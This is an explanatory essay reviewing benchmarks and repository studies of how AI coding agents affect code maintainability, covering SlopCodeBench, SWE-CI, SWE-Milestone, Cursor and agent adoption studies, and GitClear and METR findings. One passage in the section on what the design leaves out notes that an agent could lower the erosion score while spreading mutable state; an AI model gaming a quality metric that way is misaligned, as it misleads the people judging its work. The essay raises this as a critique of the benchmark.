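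*slop code bench*, a post about an early release with 18 problems, describes 21 runs of two OpenAI models on each of three problems, including the search tool. Almost every agent passed the search tool's first two checkpoints, but none passed another once the task required structural patterns. Results also varied more at later checkpoints between runs with the same model and settings. Across the three problems, the standard deviation of the test pass rate rose from 12% of its mean at the first checkpoint to 31% at the last. The post attributes this to early design decisions whose effects compound. That is plausible, but later checkpoints are also harder, which could be enough to explain the wider spread.

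### How the benchmark measures decline

SlopCodeBench measures two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. The calculation first gives each function a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines, without blank lines or comments. Because of the square root, a function that is four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is then

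erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. The largest has 100 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. The second has 25 lines and a complexity of 4, so its mass is 20. The third has 36 lines and a complexity of 6, so its mass is 36. Only the largest exceeds the complexity limit of 10, so erosion is 120/176 = 0.68.

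An agent now has to add a feature that needs three decisions and 44 lines. It can put the feature in the largest function or write a separate function for it.

| Version | Mass above the limit | Total mass | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 120 | 176 | 0.68 |
| Feature patched into the largest function | 180 | 236 | 0.76 |
| Feature in a separate function | 120 | 202.5 | 0.59 |

The separate function lowers erosion even though it increases the program's total mass, because erosion measures how concentrated the complexity is rather than how much there is. The cut-off can also make erosion jump after a small change. Removing two decisions from the largest function in the original program would lower that function's complexity to 10 and the program's erosion from 0.68 to 0. Such jumps matter less in a program with hundreds of functions.

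The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are clones or match a list of wasteful patterns:

verbosity = lines that are clones, wasteful or both / all lines of code

Suppose a 200-line program has 30 lines that match a wasteful pattern and 20 that are clones, with 10 lines in both groups. Its verbosity is 40/200 = 0.20. One of the patterns is `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. Many of these patterns are matters of style and would hardly slow down a later change. Clones like the six copies of the tax formula are more serious.

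### How the agents' programs changed

None of the 15 agents tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests and the agent has solved every earlier checkpoint, so failing one test at the first checkpoint rules out all the later ones. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover the main behaviour, at 66.8% of checkpoints. The low solve rate therefore doesn't show that most of its programs were useless or that they got worse.

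The structural scores are better evidence of decline. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, the number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Programs naturally gain complex functions as they grow, but erosion and verbosity are shares, so growth alone doesn't raise them. Most of the rise in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

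For comparison, the researchers calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
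| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Verbosity rose in the human repositories almost as often as in the agents' programs, and the main difference is the size of the change. However, the growth rates are per step, and the steps don't represent equal amounts of work. An agent's step is one checkpoint, while a repository's is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be an afternoon or a year.

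Erosion levels are easier to compare, and they suggest that most of the gap between agents' code and human code was already there in the first version. Agents' code averages 0.34 higher than human code. A problem has 5.4 checkpoints on average, so the agent extends its program about 4.4 times. At 0.0264 per extension, erosion rises by only about 0.12 over a typical problem.

The repositories are still an imperfect control, because nobody had people solve the same 36 problems. Most of the problems ask for command-line tools or web services, which have to handle many different commands or requests. Programmers often do that with a long, flat list of `if` statements, which scores high but is easy to read, like the month-name switch. The human sample includes many other kinds of software, such as libraries for scientific computing. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap, because repositories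 with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as those with more than 10,000.

A high score can also reflect a reasonable choice. The widely used library `transformers` has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it implements each family of models separately, repeating much of the same code. Changing all of them takes more work, but programmers can change one family without breaking the others.

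### A command parser that grew from 38 to 240 lines

In one problem, forge, the agent writes a command-line tool that manages shared computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7's `main` function had 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to 1,425.

The first version used `argparse`, Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version read them in a handwritten loop. Users can write an option in two ways, `--role admin` or `--role=admin`, and the loop had a separate branch for each. In simplified form, the code for one option looks like this:

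```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[position + 1]
    position += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word.split("=", 1)[1]
    position += 1
```

The function repeated this pair of branches for seven options. One helper function could have replaced them all, but the agent never wrote one. After the loop, a second set of nested `if` statements chose between seven kinds of resource and the commands for each.

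Like the update function in k10s, `main` grew through small additions that each made sense. A limit of 10 on cyclomatic complexity would have flagged it at the first checkpoint, when it was still short enough to fix in a few minutes.

### Whether erosion makes the next checkpoint harder

The average cost of a checkpoint grew by a factor of 2.2 over a problem. To see whether poor structure caused the increase, the researchers tested how well a program's scores at one checkpoint predicted the agent's results at the next.

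| Measure of the current code | Correlation with passing the next checkpoint | Correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of clones | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass and was weakly related to cost. Lines of code predicted both outcomes better. Cut-offs of 8 and 12 and different ways of weighting length gave similar results.

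These figures seriously weaken the case for using erosion as a measure of maintainability. They show that agents' code becomes more concentrated in complex functions, but not that this concentration makes agents fail. Even the link with cost may arise because later checkpoints have longer programs and more requirements. Erosion could still matter more in larger codebases or to people reading the code, but SlopCodeBench didn't test either possibility.

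### Newer models on the leaderboard

The company Snorkel AI supports the benchmark and publishes a leaderboard. In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* listed 34 runs, including these:

| Model | Effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
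| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.754 | 0.363 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.789 | 0.391 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest solve rate, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, and that difference could be due to chance. The leaderboard had no results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

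Newer models do not always write cleaner code. GPT-6 Sol had a much higher erosion score than GPT-5.5, and even GPT-6 Astra's was somewhat higher. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, seems to matter about as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 all had lower erosion at extra high effort than at medium, but they cost two to four times as much to run. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 also solved slightly fewer checkpoints at the higher setting.

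All eight erosion scores are above the human average of 0.34. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.158 is below the human average of 0.19, but this may not mean that it now writes less wasteful code than people do. The two figures may not be comparable because the list of wasteful patterns has grown from the 137 described in the researchers' paper to 341, and Snorkel AI does not report new scores for the human repositories.

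One column of the leaderboard also contradicts its own definition. It is supposed to show the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern, as found by the tool AST-Grep. Verbosity counts those lines plus clones, so it can't be lower. Yet for GPT-5.5 the column shows 0.890 and verbosity is 0.319. In October, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* had listed the same run with 0.249 in that column and 0.269 for verbosity, which fits the definition. Erosion doesn't depend on the pattern list and mostly stayed the same between the two dates, although one GLM 5.1 run went from 0.550 to 0.698.

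The leaderboard also lists some models several times with identical settings. GPT-5.4 has three such rows, with erosion scores of 0.280, 0.394 and 0.509. These match three runs in the researchers' paper that used different prompts. The lowest score, also the lowest on the leaderboard, came from a prompt that told the agent to avoid wasteful code. In the paper's experiments, such prompts improved the starting scores but hardly slowed the decline.

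### What the design leaves out

Erosion is based on cyclomatic complexity, so it doesn't account for state. In the shop program, `complete_order` changes eight fields but has a mass of 1 × √10, or about 3, while `can_ship` changes nothing and has a mass of about 16. Adding more functions like `complete_order` would lower the program's erosion score, because they add to the total mass but not to the mass above the limit. An agent could therefore improve the score while spreading mutable state throughout the program.

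Each problem also starts with an empty directory. Real agents usually work in a codebase with existing conventions, helper functions and tests, which might keep their code cleaner or give them more to duplicate. The specifications work for any programming language, but the researchers ran them only in Python, so the results may not apply to languages with stricter type checking.

The standard prompt required agents only to fully solve the specification, and nobody reviewed the code or asked for refactoring between checkpoints. The results therefore show what happens when people leave agents to add features. This practice is common enough to be worth measuring, but a team that reviews and cleans up the code might get different results.

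### SWE-CI and months of real changes

Other benchmarks measure whether agents can keep existing features working over many changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories. The versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agent starts from the older version and has up to 20 rounds to pass the tests of the newer one.

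Each round involves two agents. An "architect" reads the failing tests and writes down up to five requirements, and a "programmer" changes the code to meet them. After each round, the benchmark calculates how far the code has come. If n is the number of tests that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass in the human-written newer version, the progress a is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

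a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is lower

For example, suppose that 80 tests pass at the start and 100 pass in the newer version. If 90 pass after a round, progress is 0.5. If only 60 pass, it is −0.25. The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over all the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here i is the round number. When γ is 1, every round counts equally, and when it is higher, later rounds count more. An agent with progress of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over three rounds scores 0.6 when γ is 1 and 0.77 when γ is 2. An agent that stays at 0.6 scores 0.6 either way. Chen and colleagues reason that maintainable code should make later progress easier, so later rounds should count more.

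A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions throughout in fewer than 25% of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. These rates probably understate how well agents avoid regressions in normal use, because the benchmark didn't let the programmer agent run tests, so it only learned of failures when the architect agent reported them in the next round.

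Chen and colleagues also report that regressions become more frequent in later rounds, but this was true for only 12 of the 20 models. Later rounds also contain the requirements that the agent had found too hard earlier, so the increase is weak evidence that the code was getting harder to change.

The agents' code scored worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index for all 20 models, although 15 of them did better on Pylint, a linter that checks mostly surface style. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's extra lines went toward better structure, such as shared abstractions. But they did not examine what those lines contained, and some may do work that the tests didn't require. The instructions also told the programmer to make only necessary changes, which would lead to smaller patches regardless of how the model usually writes code. The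 consistency across 20 models is notable, but a count of wins and losses doesn't show how large the differences in the index were.

### SWE-Milestone and the cost of earlier mistakes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as *EvoClaw*, tests more directly how an agent's earlier work affects its later work. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a group of commits with a single purpose, and the agent can start it only after finishing the milestones it depends on.

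Agents attempt the milestones under two conditions. In the independent condition, the agent starts each milestone from the project's human-written code. In the continuous condition, it starts from the code it has built so far. The tasks are the same, so a lower score in the continuous condition must come from the agent's earlier changes or from the longer session.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the existing tests it broke:

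precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scores were above 80% in the independent condition, but the best score in the continuous condition was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The pass rate, which is the share of milestones that agents completed without failing any test, was much lower than these scores, at 13.37% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

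Breaking a small share of the existing tests can sharply lower the score. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones. If an agent fixes 12 of the new tests and breaks 62 of the existing ones, recall is 71%, precision is 17% and the score is 28%, even though 99% of the existing tests still pass. Most of the software may therefore still work at a score of 38%, but 62 broken tests could mean that several features important to the project's users fail.

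The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but regressions accumulated. Deng and colleagues traced each broken test through the later milestones and found that inherited failures became more common. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the original mistakes made by Opus 4.6. About 57% of the failures came from logic errors, in which the agent changed the right part of the program but wrote incorrect code. The rest came from missing components and unnecessary changes.

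The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents' mistakes accumulate, but it doesn't show that tangled code causes them. As in the weekday task, a later milestone can fail because an earlier feature is missing or wrong, even if the code is tidy. Deng and colleagues did not measure duplication or complexity. They tested models from early 2026 or earlier, so current models' performance may decline less.

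The agents' working habits also correlated with their scores. Among models from the same company, those that read and searched the code more tended to do better. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst. These correlations may arise simply because stronger models have better habits. But running tests after each edit would catch many regressions before agents build the next milestone on them.

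## What repositories show after agents arrive

In SlopCodeBench, SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone, agents work without human help. In a real project, people choose the tasks, reject some changes and clean up others, so the code may decline less than in a benchmark. Researchers can check this in the public histories of projects on GitHub, but it is hard to estimate what would have happened without the agent, because busy, growing projects may be the most likely to adopt one, and their code would have become more complex anyway.

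### How difference-in-differences works

The strongest of these studies use difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Suppose a project has a total cognitive complexity of 1,000 before it adopts an agent and 1,500 six months later. If similar projects without an agent went from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same six months, the adopter would probably have gained about 200 points anyway. Researchers using this method would therefore attribute 300 points to the agent, rather than the 500 they would get from a simple before-and-after comparison.

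This works only if, without the agent, the adopter would have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in the months before adoption. The method removes the effects of lasting differences between projects, such as a team's habits, and of events that affect every project in the same month. It can't remove the effects of a change that coincides with adoption and happens only in the adopting projects, such as a new lead programmer introducing an agent and starting a major rewrite.

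### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, and most fell between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that used the same main language and whose earlier activity made them about equally likely to adopt Cursor. SonarQube measured the code in every project each month.

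Projects adopted Cursor at different times, so a late adopter could also serve as a comparison for an early one until the late adopter started using Cursor. To estimate Cursor's effect, He and colleagues fitted a model to all the project-months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without the tool, and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome.

In the first month, commits rose by 55% and projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. Complexity stayed higher, by an average of 42% over the period after adoption, and static analysis warnings rose by 30%.

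The 42% refers to the total cognitive complexity of the whole project, which grows as people add code. The main model adjusts for lines of code, but in a second model that follows size, output and complexity from month to month, Cursor's effect on complexity is only 9% and its effect on warnings disappears. He et al. conclude that most of the additional warnings come from faster growth, and that code written with Cursor is also somewhat more complex in itself.

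The paper also tests whether complexity slows a project down later. In its model, the logarithm of next month's added lines falls by 0.718 for each unit rise in the logarithm of complexity. Doubling the complexity therefore multiplies the added lines by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. The paper gives the fall as 64.5%, which doesn't match its coefficient. Either fall would be serious, but lines added is a poor measure of speed, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

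Even so, complexity can't explain why the early gain vanished so fast. By the same model, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain, which He and colleagues consider unlikely. They suspect that many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, which fits this explanation. But developers may also be more likely to edit those files in months when they are working hard on the project.

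A configuration file shows only that someone tried Cursor, so He and colleagues looked separately at projects where the people who had edited the file made at least 80% of the commits. Complexity and warnings rose more in those projects, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not with coding without AI.

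### Later studies of agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Most of the projects studied adopted an agent in mid-2025. The study separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor from 117 that already used one. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

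| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent, no earlier AI editor | Agent, earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Share of duplicate lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |
| Total cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose by a similar amount in all three groups, but the change in speed differed between them. In projects new to AI, lines added stayed well above the expected level for at least six months, so the gain from an agent doesn't always fade as quickly as the gain from Cursor did.

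The last column is the weakest evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found only 73 comparison projects for those 117 adopters, and the adopters' complexity was already above its expected level two months before their first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that early rise, though the AI editor might have. Good matches were hard to find in general because few other projects looked much like the adopters. To make the groups comparable, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that estimated how likely each project was to adopt an agent. It separated adopters from other projects with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation.

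In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026; not the HECATE group) found a much smaller rise. They identified 1,888 projects that had committed an agent's configuration file, and based their main analysis on the 603 with a genuine period before adoption. Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python, and cyclomatic complexity rose by 3% to 4% across all languages.

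The 42% is a change in a project's total complexity, while the 11% is a change per function, so the two are not directly comparable, although Xu and colleagues describe the 11% as a quarter of the earlier estimate. A fairer comparison is the 9% from He and colleagues' model that follows size more closely, which is almost the same as the 11%. Together, the two studies suggest that adoption raises complexity by roughly a tenth beyond what growth explains. If every function changed equally, one that scored 10 would now score 11, which few readers would notice. The same average could also result from a small number of functions becoming much worse.

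Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether agents drive away newcomers, either by taking the easy tasks or by making the code harder to read. They found no significant decline in newcomers, even in groups of projects where complexity had risen. Perhaps the rise was too small to put people off, or newcomers now use agents to help them read the code.

The main analysis excludes two-thirds of the 1,888 projects because difference-in-differences needs data from before the agent arrived. The method therefore can't assess a project that an agent has worked on from the start. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* suggests that such projects are now common. They also most resemble SlopCodeBench.

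Not every study finds a decline. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found that adoption was not associated with worse code quality or lasting gains in productivity. Bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after adoption, but projects took longer to resolve issues. Developers in its survey generally thought AI helped them contribute but worried about the quality of other people's AI-generated code.

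Companies may get more lasting gains in speed than open-source projects. Murphy-Hill et al. (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's early-2026 rollout of command-line agents and found that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests. That figure measures output and doesn't show how the code itself changed.

### Problems that AI commits add and remove

Studies of adoption can't show which lines the agent wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead examined individual commits that credit an AI tool. They searched GitHub's public records for traces such as the account name of Copilot's agent, an Anthropic email address or a line naming an AI tool as co-author. They kept projects with at least 100 stars and code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 302,579 commits in 6,299 projects. They checked a random sample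 of 100 commits by hand and confirmed all 99 that were still available.

This method rarely labels human work as AI work, but it misses AI code that leaves no trace. Developers who let the tool sign its commits may also work differently from those who don't.

Liu and colleagues ran linters and a security scanner on the files affected by each commit, just before and after the change. They counted a problem as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 introduced problems, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were likely errors and 4.7% were security issues. Only 9.1% of commits introduced any, and those commits averaged 17.5 each. Older accounts of the study give different figures. For example, Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* puts the share of commits that introduced problems at more than 15%.

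The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was a handler that catches every kind of error, like the one in `stock_left`. Many of the others were minor, such as unused variables. Undefined names made up more than four-fifths of the likely errors. In one case, Devin added a call that passed `cache`, a name that was not defined in that function. Any user who reached the line would have got an error, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

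But the same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced. The totals are close partly because of how the study counted. If an agent moved a function with an unused variable to another file, the smell counted as fixed in the old file and introduced in the new one. The rule for fixes was also looser than the rule for new problems, because any problem that disappeared counted as fixed, even if the commit hadn't changed that line. For likely errors and security issues, the AI commits introduced more than they fixed.

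Liu and colleagues then looked for each AI-introduced problem in the latest version of its project and found that 22.7% were still there. They interpret this as persistent technical debt. But they did not track problems that people introduced, so the figure can't show whether AI-introduced problems are more likely to survive. Some problems, such as unused variables, may also survive because nobody minds them.

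A problem can also disappear without being repaired, when someone deletes the code around it. The researchers searched every branch of each project, including side branches that developers may have abandoned, so some of the problems counted as fixed may never have reached the main code. The survival rate was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). This could mean that most repairs happen early and the remaining problems stay for a long time, but the older commits also came from earlier tools.

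### AI-generated code beside older human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues compared AI code with human code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (March 2026). They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They then matched 36,855 pieces of AI code, mostly functions, with 65,391 pieces of human code. Each piece of human code was from the same project and in the same language as its AI match, and predated the project's first known use of AI. Where possible, its length was within 20% of the AI code's.

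The differences were small or absent across 77 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume. Some of the other results favoured the AI code.

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| High-risk CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Days until another developer changed the code | 28.3 | 11.2 |

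CodeQL is a static analysis tool that looks for security flaws and other defects. Its most common alerts in both groups were for unused code, but error-handling problems made up a larger share of the alerts for AI code.

These results are good evidence that AI code can look much like the code around it when people have chosen, edited and kept it. They are weaker evidence about agents, because most of the comments credited ChatGPT, which suggests that people pasted the code from a chat. Developers who record where a function came from may also review it more carefully than most developers do.

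The matching affects some of the results too. AI and human code had similar lengths because Mao and colleagues selected them that way. Longer functions tend to have more branches, so this also brings the complexity scores closer together. If AI tools tend to write longer functions than people would for the same job, this design would hide it. The AI files also had a higher share of comments, but the researchers had found those files through their comments.

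AI commits needed slightly more follow-up than human commits after a week. The difference was clear after 30 and 90 days, when AI commits had more later edits and a slightly higher chance of a bug fix. Most of this came from a minority of commits. But the human commits came from periods when each project's size was stable, and code probably needs fewer changes then, with or without AI.

In tests where a model writes code from a prompt, its code often looks simpler than human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI code was less complex in structure but more repetitive, with frequent unused code and leftover debugging statements, while human code was more prone to maintainability and design problems. The lower complexity is not necessarily an advantage, because the paper also describes the AI code as shallow, and code that leaves out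 necessary cases has fewer branches.

### GitClear's figures on duplication

The most alarming figures come from GitClear, which sells code analytics. With GitKraken, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these results, partly from an interview with GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, who wrote the study:

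| Measure | Change from the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Duplication (five or more repeated lines in a row) | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Moved code | −70% |
| Changes to code untouched for over a year | −74% |

Programmers often move code when they turn part of one function into a shared helper, so GitClear treats the fall in moved code as a sign of less reuse. This matches RepoReuse, which found that agents in controlled conditions often rewrote functions instead of calling them. The error-hiding measure counts catch blocks, stubbed methods and operators that skip over missing values. Many of these are legitimate, so a rise in the measure doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed.

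A trend over time can't show how much of the change AI caused. Third Bit lists before-and-after comparisons without a control group as one of twelve mistakes, because hiring, new tools and other changes happen in the same months. The mix of projects and programmers could also have changed since 2023.

The size of the increase is another reason for caution. LeadDev reports that AI assisted a quarter of all commits. If all commits were the same size and the human ones had not changed, the AI-assisted quarter would need more than four times the original duplication rate to raise the total by 81%. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, found about half as much duplication in AI code as in human code. Agents may make larger commits, many AI commits may be unmarked, and people may be duplicating more code themselves. Harding also says duplication has recently been rising more slowly.

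Software Improvement Group, another vendor, concludes in *State of Software 2026* (2026) that AI-generated code is less maintainable than human code, especially in large systems. It also estimates that only 1.9% of enterprise code in production is AI-generated. The figure can be this low even though agents now write a large share of new changes, because most of the code companies run is old.

### When other developers review or change the code

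All of these studies infer maintainability from metrics or from later edits. A more direct test is to give the code to another developer. Borg and colleagues did this in *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment in which developers worked by hand on code that others had written with or without an AI assistant. Earlier use of AI had no clear effect on the later work. One subgroup showed at most a small improvement in Code Health, the CodeScene score that Borg's team also used in their refactoring study.

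However, the experiment covers a single handover, while the problems in k10s built up over seven months. Borg and colleagues also point out that assistants had become far more capable within half a year of the experiment. They worry that developers who rely on AI too much might build up "cognitive debt".

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers whether they would accept 296 AI patches, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked, and most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of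 the time would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when tests were used. Maintainability accounts for only some of the rejections. The maintainers gave one main reason for each, and these reasons included failing to fix the problem and breaking other code, as well as poor code quality.

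The agents had only one attempt at each patch, while human contributors can revise theirs after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which could be a reason to reject a patch in normal review. The human versions of the changes averaged about 17 lines, so the study doesn't show how reviewers would judge a large feature.

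### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the tools.

| Study | AI tools | Latest data or model |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cursor | August 2025 |
| METR | Five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents that open pull requests | November 2025 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT | December 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Devin | March 2026 |

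None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the assistants in *Echoes of AI* are older still. Model generation clearly matters, since code quality mostly improved in METR's study when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Opus 4. GPT-5's code was much worse in quality than that of Anthropic's models. The 35% to 43% rises in complexity may therefore overstate the effect of current models, but SlopCodeBench gives no reason to assume that each new model writes cleaner code.

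How people use the tool also matters. Autocomplete suggests a few lines at a time and a chat window returns code to paste in, so a person decides where everything goes. An agent can make those decisions itself across many files. The more reassuring results come mainly from studies of pasted code and assistants, while the lasting rises in complexity come from studies of Cursor and agents. This difference in use could also explain why Mao and colleagues found that AI commits were smaller than human ones, while Robbes and Matricon found that commits made with agents were larger.

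Comparing two functions of equal length can't show that an agent should have reused an existing function or that it spread a feature over too many files. These mistakes become more likely as a change involves more of the project. The studies of whole projects can detect some of the effects but can't trace them to particular decisions.

Findings on duplication may seem to conflict largely because tools define it differently. SonarQube usually counts a block only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens, while GitClear counts blocks of five lines. An agent that copies many short passages could therefore raise GitClear's figure without changing SonarQube's. Neither tool is designed to catch clones like the two postcode functions, a type of clone that *More Code, Less Reuse* found more often in agents' code.

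Some studies measure problems per line or per function, while others measure the total, which grows with the amount of code even if quality stays the same. He and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the increase in warnings disappeared once their model accounted for code growth. The rate is a better guide to how well an agent writes code, while the total is closer to how much work maintainers will have.

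## From poor structure to failures and security flaws

Structural problems such as clones and code smells harm users only after several things go wrong in turn, so a count of them doesn't measure how many cause harm. The evidence is much better for some steps in this sequence than for others.

### An access check in two places

Suppose the shop sells to companies, and only the person who placed an order may see it. Two endpoints check this rule separately, one for the order page and one for the invoice.

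```python
def show_order(user, order):
    if user.id != order.buyer_id:
        raise Forbidden()
    return order_page(order)

def download_invoice(user, order):
    if user.id != order.buyer_id:
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice_pdf(order)
```

The shop then decides that everyone who currently works for a company may see its orders. An agent changes the condition in `show_order` to `user.company_id != order.company_id` but leaves `download_invoice` as it was. The buyer's colleagues can now open the order but get an error when they ask for the invoice, which is a reliability failure. The old check in `download_invoice` is also a security flaw, because a buyer who has left the company can still download the invoice.

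The path from duplication to harm has five steps:

1. Someone copies a rule.
2. A later change updates one copy.
3. The person or agent making the change misses the other copy.
4. The tests check the new rule only in the first place.
5. The fault reaches users.

In this case, the agent adds a test that a colleague can open the order page. The old invoice tests check that the buyer can download the invoice and that a stranger can't, so they still pass. Each endpoint has a cyclomatic complexity of 2 before and after the change, so a limit on complexity wouldn't catch the fault either.

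### How often inconsistent copies contain faults

RepoReuse and similar studies show that agents often duplicate code, which supports step 1. The best evidence on what happens to the copies afterwards comes from older research on human-written code. For *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues searched five systems for groups of similar code and asked their developers about the differences between the copies.

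| Groups of clones | Number |
|---|---|
| All groups | 1,427 |
| Copies differed | 724 |
| Developers had not intended the difference | 203 |
| Developers confirmed a fault | 107 |

About one group in 13 therefore contained a confirmed fault, even though all five systems were already in use. Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, 44 had other effects that users could see, and 46 had effects that they couldn't. In one pair, only one copy checked that a list existed before using it, so the other could crash.

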